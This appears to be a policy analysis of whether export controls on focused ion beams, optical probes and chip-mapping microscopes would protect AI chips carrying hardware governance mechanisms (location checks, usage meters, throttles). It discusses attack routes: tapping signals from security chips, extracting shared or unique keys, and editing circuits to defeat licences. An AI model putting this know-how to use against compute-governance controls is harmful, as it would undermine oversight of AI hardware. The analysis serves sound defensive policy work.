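At six or seven hours a chip and $350 an hour, Tarnovsky's method would cost $2,100 to $2,450 per chip. If one security chip governs eight AI processors on the same board, the higher figure comes to about $300 a processor, or 1% of its assumed $30,000 price. To cover 100,000 processors, the attacker would have to attack 12,500 security chips, which would take about 15 tool-years instead of the 167 in the earlier per-chip example. Five older instruments could do this in three years.

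Infineon responded to Tarnovsky that the risk was manageable because "you are just attacking one computer", according to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*. That is reasonable for a laptop, but less so if the chip controls eight AI processors and its owner has thousands of boards. Newer security chips are presumably harder to break than the SLE 66, but *Defense-in-Depth* concludes that a mesh of shield wires, a common protection, can still be vulnerable to an attacker with an advanced FIB.

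An attacker may not need to open the security chip. In the first pay-TV cards with a separate encryption chip, that chip computed the key for the current channel and sent it to the main processor, which determined whether to pass it on. According to *Tamper Resistance*, hackers tapped the wire between the two chips. A governed processor that acts on an unprotected "permission granted" signal from another chip would have much the same weakness.

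Designers can put the mechanism inside the processor, but large processors increasingly consist of several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in one package. Most proposals for securing one common type of chiplet package put authentication in a central chiplet, according to *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*. If the maker builds that chiplet on an older process, the attacker regains some of the advantage they would have against a separate security chip.

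### Secrets stored in the processor

An old tool may well be able to read permanent memory inside an AI processor. Zonenberg and colleagues think their method applies broadly across manufacturers and process nodes, though they demonstrated it only at 40 nm. Memory's regular structure makes it easy to find. The cells the team read also include a transistor with thick insulation to withstand high voltages, and such transistors shrink more slowly than the rest of the chip.

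However, this method destroys the chip, and an attacker needs the key of a working chip to fool a location check. In the cost formula, q is therefore 100%, and no amount of spending produces a working chip whose key the attacker knows. So the strongest example of an old tool defeating a recent product doesn't carry over to location checks that give each chip its own key.

Attacks made with older tools do carry over to secrets that many chips share. If every chip used the same key to decrypt its firmware, an attacker could destroy a few processors to get the key, then search the firmware for a flaw that unlocks all the others. Kömmerling and Kuhn saw this pattern many times in pay-TV piracy, where invasive work on a few cards led to cheaper attacks that anyone could repeat within seconds. Designers can prevent this theft by storing only public keys on the chip, as Petrie proposes, though the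 attacker might still learn something useful from the circuits.

To steal a unique key from a processor and keep the processor working, an attacker needs a less destructive tool. Optical probing is the obvious candidate because it works through the back of the silicon and can leave the circuits intact. Lohrke and colleagues say their 2018 attack threatens, in principle, every chip that uses SRAM, a fast type of memory found in nearly all processors.

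The attack is less certain to work on the latest AI chips. Silicon blocks visible light, so these tools use infrared, which even very good lenses can focus only to a spot about 200 nanometres across. On a 5 nm-generation chip, a spot that size covers several memory cells. An attacker can sometimes separate the overlapping signals by repeating the measurement many times, but success at 20 nm doesn't show whether the attack would work on these newer chips.

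Learning the attack would also be harder. The RP2350 team could write their own test patterns into blank chips and compare them with what the instrument showed. An attacker who buys an AI processor probably could not write to its security memory, but could practise on another product with the same memory design, if there is one made on a similar manufacturing process.

### Changing the processor's logic

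To defeat a usage licence, an attacker has to alter the meter or the throttle while keeping the rest of the processor working. This is the attack that older tools are least likely to be good enough for.

Cutting one wire may not defeat Petrie's design, in which each security circuit starts with an allowance of zero and blocks the work it controls until a valid licence arrives. A broken circuit would generally keep blocking that work, so the attacker has to make the circuit behave as if it had received a licence, which may mean adding a connection. *Tamper Resistance* puts a FIB's precision in laying down new material at a few tens of nanometres. On the finest layers of an AI chip, a misplaced connection could easily touch the next wire.

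Editing was difficult even on much older chips. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) discusses a chip with 250-nanometre features and five layers of wiring. Universities rented out FIBs from $50, but the paper calls bringing the chip's internal signals to the surface "quite a challenging task" that would take a lot of training. The researchers considered other ways of reading the memory.

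Small differences in reliability add up when an attack needs several edits. If each edit succeeds with probability s, one failure ruins the chip, and failures are independent, then k edits destroy a share

q = 1 − s^k

of the chips. For an attack with ten edits:

| Success rate per edit | Share of chips destroyed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 10% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 80% | 89% |

The 10% and 40% are the loss rates assumed in the earlier example, where the cost per working chip rose from $5,600 to $23,300. So an older tool would make the attack much more expensive even if it only raised the failure rate of each edit from 1% to 5%. Petrie proposes putting thousands of security circuits on each chip, and an attacker who had to make 1,000 edits per chip would destroy 63% of the chips even if each edit succeeded 99.9% of the time.

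The important unknown is how reliably each kind of FIB can edit a 5 nm-generation chip, and this can't be inferred from beam width. Chip makers must have a fair idea from editing their own prototypes, so a government considering a control should ask them.

### Power wiring on the back

Most chips carry power and signals in the same stack of wiring on the front, which leaves the back as bare silicon. That is why optical probing and many FIB edits go through the back. With the 2 nm generation, chipmakers are starting to move the power wiring to the back.

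*Design Space Exploration of Backside Clock Meshes* (2026), a chip design study, explains that moving the power grid to the back of the chip frees up wiring layers on the front, because the grid uses many of them. The study also explores moving part of the clock network, which keeps the chip's circuits in step, to the back. The clock wires would have to fit around the power grid, leaving even less of the back uncovered.

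The study is not about failure analysis, but a dense power grid would probably hinder an attacker. Metal blocks infrared light, so an old optical probe would detect little through the grid. Removing the metal might cut power to the circuits the attacker wants to watch. A FIB could cut through the grid, but the operator would have to avoid cutting power to nearby circuits or repair the damage afterwards.

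Chip makers have the same problem when their own chips fail, so they will need tools and methods that get around it. If they do this with new instruments rather than better sample preparation on existing ones, the gap between old and new instruments will widen, which would make an export control more useful.

Secure metering probably won't be in enough chips until 2032 to 2034, as estimated earlier, and many of those chips are likely to have power wiring on the back. Evidence from chips with bare backs may not reliably predict how well attacks would work on them.

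### Routes that need no ion beam

Attacks on the RP2350 also show how often an attacker can avoid the most expensive instruments. Raspberry Pi, the chip's maker, offered a prize for extracting a secret from it and doubled the prize to $20,000 when nobody had won by the first deadline. The company's *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries, all requiring physical access to the chip.

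*Security through Transparency*, a research paper on the contest, describes five attacks on the chip's secure boot using voltage, electromagnetic and laser disturbances, as well as the FIB attack on its memory. The chip had dedicated protection against such disturbances, and only the memory attack needed an ion beam. Some recent attacks on protected computing platforms have also used cheap equipment that isn't made for failure analysis. If such a method works on a governed chip, the age of the attacker's FIB doesn't matter under the cheapest-route rule.

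However, manufacturers can fix the flaws that make cheap attacks possible. Raspberry Pi strengthened the start-up code and fixed a flaw involving loss of power in the next version of its chip, the A4. It did not fix the memory weakness, which the winners had exploited "at significant expense", according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*.

*Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) then describes an attack that re-enables a disabled debugging interface on the A4. The researchers used a laser and a photon-emission microscope, a failure-analysis instrument that finds active circuits by the faint light they give off. Attackers may therefore need more specialised instruments as designers fix the easier flaws, though this evidence comes from only one inexpensive chip.

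### Where the objection holds

| What the attacker needs to do | Would an older tool probably be enough? |
|---|---|
| Break or bypass a security chip outside the processor | Yes |
| Image the processor's layout to look for weaknesses | Yes, given time |
| Read a secret that many processors share, destroying a few of them | Probably |
| Cut one wide wire in an upper layer | Possibly |
| Read a unique key and keep the processor working | Uncertain today, and less likely with power wiring on the back |
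| Make several edits in the finest layers and keep the processor working | Probably not |

The objection is strongest where the attacker does not need the chip that the instrument works on to survive, or where that chip is an older design, and weakest where every processor needs delicate work and has to survive it. A control on new instruments would therefore do most to protect mechanisms inside the main processor that have no shared secret and no flaw that is cheap to exploit. Few governed chips today would have such mechanisms.

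What counts as an old tool will also change. Suppose a governed chip sold in 2032 uses a process from 2030. If the instrument that reads its memory is seven years older than the process, as in the RP2350 attack, it would date from 2023. Owners already have instruments from that year, and a ban on new sales wouldn't take them away.

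## What export rules already cover and what a new control would have to specify

US export controls already cover one kind of failure-analysis instrument. Entry 3B903 on the US control list applies to certain scanning electron microscopes (SEMs) designed to image chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added the entry in September 2024 through *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). Its stated reason was that a specialised SEM can help someone reverse-engineer a chip's design. The aim was to protect chip innovation in the United States and other supplier countries, not governed AI chips.

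### What entry 3B903 covers

A scanning electron microscope (SEM) falls under 3B903 only if it meets all seven conditions in *The Commerce Control List* (eCFR). The conditions had not changed as of 12 August 2026.

| Condition | How it helps someone copy a chip |
|---|---|
| The stage holding the chip moves to within 30 nm of its target | Each image lands where it should |
| Laser interferometry measures the stage's position | Light waves act as a very fine ruler |
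| Laser interferometry also calibrates positions within each image | Distances stay accurate out to the edges |
| Images can exceed 200 million pixels | Fewer images cover the chip |
| Neighbouring images overlap by less than 5% | Less time goes on imaging the same area twice |
| Stitching overlap is under 50 nm | Wires line up where two images meet |
| The accelerating voltage exceeds 21 kV | The electrons penetrate further below the surface |

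Together, these conditions describe a machine for mapping whole chips. If each pixel covers 5 nanometres, a third of the width of an AI processor's finest wires, a 200-million-pixel image covers a square about 71 micrometres across. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so mapping it takes roughly 160,000 images per layer of wiring. Even small positioning errors would make it hard to follow a wire across the chip.

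An ordinary laboratory SEM may have an equally fine beam, but its stage usually has no laser interferometer, so it fails at least two of the seven conditions. The entry also exempts SEMs that accept the standard wafer carriers used in chip factories. Some of these exempt SEMs fall under another entry, 3B993, which covers machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or less on 300-millimetre wafers.

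Requiring all seven conditions spares most laboratories, but it makes the control easy for manufacturers to avoid by changing a design. A microscope whose images overlap by 10% would be exempt, yet it needs only about 11% more images than one with a 5% overlap. Officials could instead judge the machine by what it can do, whatever its factory setting. The maker would then have to lock the setting to keep the exemption, and a buyer might find a way to unlock it.

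Recovering a circuit from images requires aligning the layers and working out what connects to what. A companion entry, 3D907, covers software designed to do this from SEM images and produce either a multi-layer layout file or a netlist, which lists a circuit's components and connections. Two more entries, 3D901 and 3E901, cover the software and know-how for developing or producing the microscopes.

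The software control could hinder an attacker more than the microscope control, because tracing circuits by hand takes a lot of skilled labour. But software is much easier to smuggle than a microscope, and a capable team could write its own.

### Who can get a licence

Both 3B903 and 3D907 require a licence for exports to every country, unless an exception applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes it will approve exports to a group of mostly allied countries and refuse exports to a second group, which includes China and other countries that raise national-security concerns or are under a US arms embargo. It reviews all other exports case by case, considering whether they could add to the military potential of a country in the second group.

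The main exception is for countries that have adopted equivalent controls on the same item. Another exception covers servicing and replacement parts. It does little harm in a rule meant to stop people from copying chips, but it could be a serious gap in a control on focused ion beam (FIB) tools, whose ion sources wear out. If the aim is to limit how many hours an attacker can use these tools, restricting spare parts matters almost as much as restricting new machines.

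The rules also apply inside the United States, where giving a foreign national access to the controlled software or know-how counts as an export. This is one of the few ways an export control directly limits an attacker's skill. For these entries, a licence is needed only if the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence is in a country facing a presumption of denial. Employees and contractors who already had access when the rule took effect can keep it.

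The United States adopted 3B903 alongside several partners, outside the multilateral regimes, which require unanimous agreement. The Bureau's online table lists the countries that qualify for the partner exception and the items covered for each. Japan matters most because two major SEM makers, Hitachi High-Tech and JEOL, are based there. Japan announced plans for a similar control in April 2024.

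### Layout recovery is only one stage of an attack

An attacker who has recovered a chip's layout still has to read a secret from the chip or change how it works, and may have to do so on every chip. The SEM used for mapping is part of the fixed cost F in the earlier cost formula. It adds nothing to the per-chip cost p, because the attacker maps a few sample chips and uses the results on the rest.

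The attacker may not need a map of the whole chip either. One proposal described earlier uses security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors. At the H100's average density, a block of that size would be about 20 micrometres across. With 5-nanometre pixels, it would fit in an image of 16 million pixels, less than a tenth of the 3B903 threshold. An ordinary SEM with a fine enough beam could take that image without stitching.

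The attacker first has to find the block, and a mapping SEM could save a lot of time if the designers have hidden it well. So 3B903 probably most slows attackers who know little about the chip and have to search large areas of it. It slows attackers much less if they have inside information or learned the block's location from an earlier project.

### Where the other instruments fall

FIBs and optical probes are already on the US list, but mostly in entries that don't require a licence for China.

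| Instrument or software | Entry | Does the list require a licence for China? |
|---|---|---|
| SEM for mapping whole chips | 3B903 | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Software that reconstructs layouts from SEM images | 3D907 | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| General-purpose SEM | Exempt from the older equipment entries | No |
| FIB for repairing or analysing chips | 3B992.b.6 | No |
| Laser or electron-beam probe for powered chips | 3B992.b.5 | No |
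| Automated wafer prober with needles | 3B992.b.3 | No |
| Photon-emission microscope | No entry that clearly fits | No |
| Mask-making equipment with a fine electron, ion or laser beam | 3B001.f.3 | Yes |

The equipment in 3B992 is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporting it requires a licence for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, but not for China in general. Exports to a Chinese company on the Entity List would still need one. The Bureau uses numbers from 990 to 999 for controls that the United States imposes alone, so allies have no agreed counterpart to follow.

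The FIB entry covers programmable, multifunctional systems specially designed for work on masks or chips, including repair and the analysis of physical layouts. A covered system must also control the beam's position to within 1 micrometre or convert digital signals with more than 12-bit accuracy. These thresholds are far too loose to single out the best instruments. A 1-micrometre error spans about 33 of the finest wires on an AI processor, and even the FIBs of 1999 were far more accurate. The thresholds are probably decades old, given that the neighbouring entry, 3B991, still exempts some mask-making equipment that was on sale before 1980.

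The entry on probing powered chips is closer to what a governed-chip control would need. It covers systems that read a running chip without touching it, using either a laser or an electron beam designed to work at 3 keV or below. A system must also have at least one of these: readings timed to a repeating signal, fine voltage measurement by an electron spectrometer, or fixtures for testing a chip's performance. Optical probes that can read a key while the chip uses it would normally be covered.

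Photon-emission microscopes don't send a beam at the chip, so the entry's wording doesn't clearly cover them. The entry on needle probes refers to wafers, so it may not cover an instrument that places a few needles on a single finished chip, which would be more useful to an attacker.

The mask-making entry is much stricter. Masks carry the patterns that factories print onto chips. Entry 3B001.f.3 covers equipment specially designed to make them with a focused electron, ion or laser beam if either of two conditions holds:

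- the beam spot is under 65 nanometres and the placement error is under 17 nanometres
- the error in aligning a second layer is under 23 nanometres

A FIB with a 7-nanometre beam easily meets the limit on spot size, but a machine designed to edit finished chips isn't specially designed to make masks. Instruments with similar beams can therefore fall under very different rules if they were built for different jobs. A seller might exploit the same distinction under a new control by marketing a chip-editing FIB as a materials-science instrument, so the control should rely on measured performance as far as possible.

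### Choosing a threshold

Beam width would be a poor threshold for FIBs. Advertised widths have barely changed since 1999, so a limit of 10 nanometres would cover most instruments, old and new, while a limit of 5 nanometres would miss most.

Regulators would do better to measure how accurately a FIB hits a target its operator can't see and how deep a hole it can make relative to the hole's width. In 1999 the error was 150 nanometres and the ratio was 12. A new entry might cover instruments with an error below 50 nanometres and a ratio above 20. At a ratio of 20, a hole 3 micrometres deep could be 150 nanometres wide, compared with 250 nanometres at the 1999 ratio.

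Those two thresholds are placeholders until chip makers supply figures on how reliably different FIBs can edit advanced chips.

Regulators also need a test that sellers can't easily manipulate. For lithography machines, which print patterns on wafers, the US list calculates resolution with a formula:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes the range of angles over which the lens gathers light. A machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.35 comes out at 36 nanometres, which is within the 45-nanometre limit. Anyone can check this from the machine's specifications. The performance of a focused ion beam (FIB) depends more on the sample and the operator, so regulators would probably need a standard test chip with buried targets in known places.

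A threshold is harder to choose for optical probes. Setting it slightly below the 200-nanometre spot of current infrared instruments would control only instruments with a smaller spot. This would be reasonable if today's instruments can't read keys from the latest AI chips, but nobody has publicly shown that they can't. If they can, the threshold would also have to cover today's instruments, including many that chip makers use for ordinary debugging.

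Any fixed threshold will also become outdated. If regulators chose one in 2027, ordinary instruments might well exceed it by the early 2030s, when metered chips could be in wide use. Raising the threshold then to spare ordinary users would remove controls on instruments that can defeat chips already sold, while leaving it unchanged would bring steadily more ordinary instruments under control. Regulators would have to review the threshold against both the governed chips in use and the instruments on sale.

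### Upgrades, software and products just below the line

A precise threshold gives companies a reason to sell products that fall just short of it. After the 2022 chip controls, Nvidia sold the A800, a version of its A100 processor with slower connections to other chips. For lithography, the US list addresses this problem with a second tier. One entry covers machines that align a new pattern with an existing one to within 1.5 nanometres, and another covers those between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. Both ranges were in the same entry in September 2024, but the less precise machines now have separate licensing rules.

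Export rules also divide some etching machines, which remove material from wafers, into two tiers. The stricter tier covers machines with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements and a gas valve that switches in under 300 milliseconds. The second tier's thresholds are 10 elements and 500 milliseconds.

A FIB control could also use two tiers. Officials might presume denial for instruments with a positioning error below 50 nanometres and review those between 50 and 100 case by case. A maker could still avoid the control by designing an instrument with an error of 101 nanometres, but losing that much accuracy would make it noticeably worse for an attacker. The second tier therefore only has to be wide enough that an attacker using an exempt instrument would ruin many more chips.

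Upgrades need separate treatment because a buyer could import an exempt instrument and improve it later. eCFR lists several controls that would be useful models:

| Gap to close | Existing US control | Possible version for failure analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware that takes an exempt machine over the threshold | 3B001.f.6 covers upgrades that improve both the resolution and the alignment of certain lithography machines | A new ion column or stage that brings a FIB within the threshold |
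| Software that does the same | 3D992.c covers equivalent lithography software | Software that uses the chip's layout to guide the beam more accurately |
| Upgrades that increase output | 3B993.f.3 covers equipment that raises the output of controlled lithography machines by more than 1% | Automation that lets one instrument treat more chips |
| Locked performance that a buyer can release later | 3D202 covers software and keys that unlock certain frequency changers, electrical equipment subject to nuclear controls | Licence keys that unlock a FIB's most accurate mode |

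The control on output matters for per-chip attacks because a control on accuracy alone would not cover automation that only makes instruments faster. In the earlier example, 20 instruments could treat 36,000 chips in three years at 10 hours per chip. If automation cut this to 8 hours, they could treat 45,000, the same increase as adding five instruments.

A new entry should also name components. The headings of many equipment entries, including 3B001 and 3B992, cover specially designed components and accessories, but the heading of 3B903 does not. A stage sold separately could therefore fall outside 3B903, even if it would turn an ordinary scanning electron microscope into a mapping machine. Another entry might still cover the stage's laser interferometer.

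The control would be broader still if it applied to any instrument that met just one of its conditions. That would make it harder to evade but cover more of the instruments that civilian laboratories use. For FIBs, a reasonable compromise would be to control only machines that meet both the accuracy and depth conditions, since a machine that is poor at either would struggle to edit the finest layers. Optical probes should have a separate entry, because an attacker doesn't need one instrument that can both read a key and alter a circuit.

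### Controlling the buyer instead

An end-user control avoids the problem of defining a new class of instrument. In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters telling several US equipment makers to halt certain shipments to two facilities of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. A Reuters report carried by Newsmax says US officials believed the facilities might make China's most advanced chips. The recipients were thought to include Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA.

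These "is-informed" letters take effect without the usual rulemaking process. In 2022, Commerce used them to restrict sales of AI chips by Nvidia and AMD and of chipmaking equipment by the same three toolmakers. It later turned those restrictions into general rules. Under the Trump administration, the letters have been fairly common but have not always led to rules.

Commerce could use letters in the same way for failure-analysis instruments. If it learned that a laboratory was attacking governed chips, it could tell US makers to stop supplying that laboratory, even with instruments below any technical threshold. The letters would not affect other buyers. A new list entry would take much longer to write, and it would affect companies in allied countries only if those countries cooperated or the US claimed wider jurisdiction.

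But a letter binds only the companies that receive it. Newsmax reported that Hua Hong may be able to replace American tools with foreign or Chinese ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Reuters that the restrictions would have no effect unless they covered shipments from US toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

*Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, adds that it was unclear whether other manufacturers had received letters or whether the ban covered more facilities. It notes that the Dutch company ASML has serviced equipment already installed in China and that Japan's Tokyo Electron has sold key inputs to Chinese firms. FDD wants Washington to work with the Dutch and Japanese governments to close such gaps, and to consider using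 the foreign direct product rule if necessary. Letters about focused ion beam (FIB) tools would leave the same gap, because Japanese and European companies also make them.

A bigger problem for governed chips is identifying the buyer. Officials find it hard to tell which chip factories make advanced chips, even though a factory is a large building with hundreds of machines. The operator's website lists Fab 6, one of the Hua Hong facilities, as a 28- and 22-nanometre plant, but Reuters reported that it was also developing a 7-nanometre process. The other facility isn't on the website and was believed to be still under construction. A laboratory for attacking chips could fit in a few rooms at a university or a commercial failure-analysis company, where its instruments would look normal.

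End-user controls would therefore work best against attackers whom intelligence agencies have already identified. A list-based control would help officials find the others, because every purchase of a high-end instrument would require an application. Officials could approve sales to established chip makers and look more closely at unfamiliar laboratories or unusually large orders.

That would be most useful against per-chip attacks. On the earlier assumptions, producing 100,000 working chips in three years would take about 60 instruments. Front companies could split the purchases, but officials would have a reasonable chance of noticing a pattern across that many applications. A class break might need only one instrument, and a single application from a plausible laboratory would be much harder to spot.

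## Tools already in use and the trade in used equipment

An export control on new sales would not stop laboratories from using the instruments they already own, which can run for decades, or from selling them or renting them out. If China already has enough suitable instruments to defeat governed chips in large numbers, the control would come too late.

The number of FIBs that can make circuit edits on advanced chips matters most. Ordinary SEMs are far more common, but their number matters less because an attacker needs only a few to map a chip.

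### How many instruments there are

Nobody appears to have published a count of either kind, for China or for the world. Instrument makers generally report revenue by division rather than units sold. Customs figures don't help much because the international tariff heading for electron microscopes, 9012, covers all non-optical microscopes and equipment for studying crystals. Its totals combine basic SEMs with the most expensive instruments.

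Even a count of FIBs would be misleading. Fujian University of Technology's *聚焦离子束双束扫描电镜（FIB）技术参数*, a specification for a combined FIB and SEM, requires an ion beam that resolves 2.5 nanometres or less. That is finer than the 7-nanometre beam used on the RP2350. But the university wanted the instrument mainly to make tiny structures and prepare samples from materials such as ceramics and stainless steel, and its list of uses doesn't include circuit edits.

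Laboratory revenue gives a rough way to estimate the number. The draft prospectus of Wintech Nano, a Suzhou company that analyses chips for other firms (胜科纳米, *招股说明书（申报稿）*, 2024), cites an industry association's figure of 8 billion yuan (about $1.13 billion) for the 2023 revenue of independent chip-analysis laboratories in China. If they charge $200 an hour for an instrument and its operator, as in the earlier example, their revenue would cover 5.6 million hours.

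| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments of all kinds, each running 6,000 hours a year | 940 | 940 |
| FIBs, if they do 10% or 30% of the work | 94 | 282 |
| FIBs fit for circuit edits, if they are a tenth or a third of those | 9 | 94 |
| The same, if chip makers, universities and state institutes have as many again | 19 | 188 |

So China may have had the equivalent of about 20 to 190 suitable instruments running full-time in 2023. If China has a quarter of the world's total, there are roughly 75 to 750 worldwide. Only the 8 billion yuan figure comes from a source on the Chinese market, and the rest are assumptions.

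The earlier per-chip attack on 100,000 chips would take 167 tool-years, so finishing it in three years would require 56 instruments running full-time. That is about three times China's stock on the low estimate and 30% of it on the high estimate. This range is too wide to show whether China already has enough instruments. To narrow it, it would be most useful for a government to find out what share of FIBs can edit the finest layers.

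Correcting some of the likely errors would raise the number. Chinese laboratories may charge less than $200 an hour, so the same revenue would pay for more hours. They may also run their instruments for much less than 6,000 hours a year. At 3,000 hours, the same work would take twice as many instruments, and an attacker who took them over could run them at night.

The stock is also growing. The same association expects the market to reach 18 to 20 billion yuan in 2027. If the number of instruments grows in proportion to revenue, China would then have between about 43 and 470 suitable FIBs, and even the low estimate would be close to the 56 needed.

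No single commercial laboratory is likely to have that many. Based on figures in its prospectus, Wintech had long-term assets worth about 1.06 billion yuan ($150 million) in June 2024. If those assets were all high-end FIBs at the assumed price of $3 million each, the company would have 50. The real number is probably much smaller because the total also includes buildings and other instruments, although accounts value older instruments at less than they cost.

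An attacker would therefore need access to tools held by many owners. A government could order laboratories to hand over their instruments or do the work themselves, while a company would have to outbid the laboratories' usual customers. So the tools already in use weaken the case for an export control much more when the attacker is a state.

The case for an export control is weaker if the governance mechanism sits in a separate security chip, because an attacker would then need only about five older FIBs. Even on the low estimate, China's independent laboratories alone have 94 FIBs of all kinds.

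### How the instruments wear out

FIBs can last a long time, as the attack on the RP2350 showed. The column, stage and vacuum chamber can outlast the computer that runs them, but an owner who keeps spare computers and copies of the software can put off that problem for years.

The ion source wears out fastest. Fujian's specification requires a source that lasts at least 1,000 hours, and another version from Fujian University of Technology requires 1,500 hours. An instrument running 6,000 hours a year would use four to six sources at those lifetimes. Without replacements, it would stop within about three months.

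At 10 hours a chip, one source treats 100 to 150 chips, so 100,000 chips would need about 670 to 1,000 sources. Stopping the supply completely would therefore be very effective. Raising the price of sources would have little effect, because a smuggler who charged $50,000 for each would add $330 to $500 per chip to the $5,000 that an attempt already costs.

Cutting off the supply of ion sources completely would be hard, though. They are small enough to carry by hand, and laboratories buy them routinely. Wintech lists them among its ordinary supplies, alongside chemicals and sandpaper. An owner could order extra sources before a control began. The most common type uses gallium, and China refines nearly all of the world's supply, so a shortage of the metal wouldn't stop a Chinese company from making its own.

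Other parts fail less often but may be harder to replace. These include high-voltage supplies, precision stages and the electronics that steer the beam. Owners of several similar instruments can repair one with parts from another, which is harder for a laboratory with only one.

How quickly a fleet shrinks depends on how many instruments fail permanently each year. The table starts with 60 instruments and shows how many still work at the start of each year.

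| Share lost each year | Tool-years in the first three years | Tool-years in three years, after a five-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 171 | 132 |
| 10% | 163 | 96 |
| 20% | 146 | 48 |

Cutting off service and spare parts would do little against an attack that starts immediately. Even if a fifth of the instruments failed each year, the attacker would get 88% of the 167 tool-years in the first three years. If the attack started five years later, the attacker would get less than a third of them. A restriction on servicing therefore has to begin well before the governed chips are in use.

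Repairs could also slow the loss of instruments. If owners could fix half of the broken instruments with parts from the other half, the annual loss would fall from 20% to 10%, and the capacity left after the five-year wait would double from 48 tool-years to 96.

### Whether the Match Act covers analysis tools

The Match Act would restrict servicing in China, but it targets chipmaking equipment. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in April 2026. The version first introduced in the U.S. Congress called on allies to adopt a policy of refusing all licences to service equipment at covered facilities. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) says the bill gave allies 150 days to show progress before the United States acted alone.

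Later in April, a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), extended the deadline to 240 days and required a licence for servicing. In June, Baumgartner offered similar text as an addition to the annual defence bill. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), defines servicing broadly, covering repair, calibration, refurbishing, software updates and training, whether in person or remote.

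The June text could affect a FIB in China in two ways. The first depends on where the FIB is. Servicing at any "key" facility needs a licence if the United States can bring the item under its export rules, with no minimum share of US parts. Key facilities include Chinese factories that make advanced chips, sites belonging to certain restricted companies, and Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment.

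The second route depends on the type of equipment, and requires a licence to service "key chokepoint" equipment almost anywhere in China. As a minimum, the text lists three control-list entries, mainly for chipmaking equipment. It does not list the entry for chip-mapping SEMs (3B903) or the one that covers most FIBs and optical probes (3B992). Officials could add other equipment if they judged that China doesn't make anything comparable in high volume, but to add these tools they would first have to treat instruments for analysing finished chips as manufacturing equipment.

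| Where the FIB is | Would servicing it need a licence under the June text? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese factory making advanced chips | Yes |
| A Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment | Yes |
| An existing foreign-owned factory in China | Generally no |
| An independent analysis laboratory | Not unless officials add FIBs to the key equipment |
| A university | Not unless officials add FIBs to the key equipment |

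The laboratories most likely to attack governed chips are in the last two rows. The gap would also help the chipmakers that the Act targets, because a chipmaker that lost the use of its own FIB could send more of its chips to an outside laboratory. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, lists Hua Hong among five companies whose factories the original bill would have covered, and Wintech's prospectus names Hua Hong as an important customer.

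Congress had not released the text of the final defence bill by early December. According to Eastland, the requirement for US permission to service machines replaces an outright ban in earlier drafts. The concession may be smaller than it sounds. Under the June text, officials must certify each year that applications for servicing licences get "the same standard" of review, and this requirement immediately follows a clause that sets a presumption of denial for exports. If the final bill keeps that wording and officials read the two clauses together, they would deny most servicing applications.

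The Act's timing doesn't suit governed chips well either. If it became law on 31 December 2026 with the June deadlines, allies would have until 28 August 2027 to match the US controls, or late October if the Commerce Department used its one extension. The Act would expire at the end of 2031, probably before metered chips are in wide use. For the Act to protect those chips, Congress would have to renew it and extend it to cover analysis instruments.

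### Whether owners could repair their own

Supporters of the Match Act expect a loss of servicing to badly damage lithography machines. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says these machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them. It argues that tighter sales rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years.

The opposing view is that China would learn to do the work itself. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, says that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make such machines. It could hire ASML's local engineers, take the machines apart and study their data.

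Both are predictions about lithography, and FIBs are probably easier to maintain without the manufacturer's help. A lithography machine has to print many wafers an hour with almost no errors, so a small loss of accuracy can make a factory unprofitable. A FIB in a laboratory can be broken for a week without stopping a production line. University staff already keep 20-year-old instruments running, and the operator can often work around a fault.

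Ending maker service for FIBs could make per-chip attacks more expensive even if it stopped very few instruments from working. An independent engineer might get a FIB working again but fail to restore its original accuracy. This would matter more to an attacker editing the finest layers of an AI chip, where a small fall in the reliability of each edit ruins many more chips. The size of the effect would depend on how much of a FIB's accuracy comes from calibration that only the maker can do.

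Ending service also has a drawback, because the maker loses information about how the instrument is used. Its engineers see the instrument's condition when they visit and may notice that it runs day and night, and remote diagnosis can reveal the same thing. Orders for parts would also show heavy use, since an instrument running 6,000 hours a year needs far more parts than one in a typical university laboratory. For laboratories that nobody yet suspects, continued service on condition that the maker can report unusual use might be more useful than a ban.

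Sellers could also put conditions on use in the original contract. Wintech warns investors that some suppliers might place extra limits on how it uses imported high-end instruments. It depends heavily on one supplier, the American company Thermo Fisher, which accounted for 50% of its purchases by value in 2021 and 68% in the first half of 2024. A seller could easily write a condition against work on governed chips, but would find it hard to enforce once the owner no longer needed the seller.

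### Buying before the control begins

A long public debate over export controls gives buyers time to stock up. Chinese companies accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, as limits on its best older-generation machines took effect and buyers feared further limits. According to an estimate in the Hindustan Times, Chinese factories now have at least 340 of these machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

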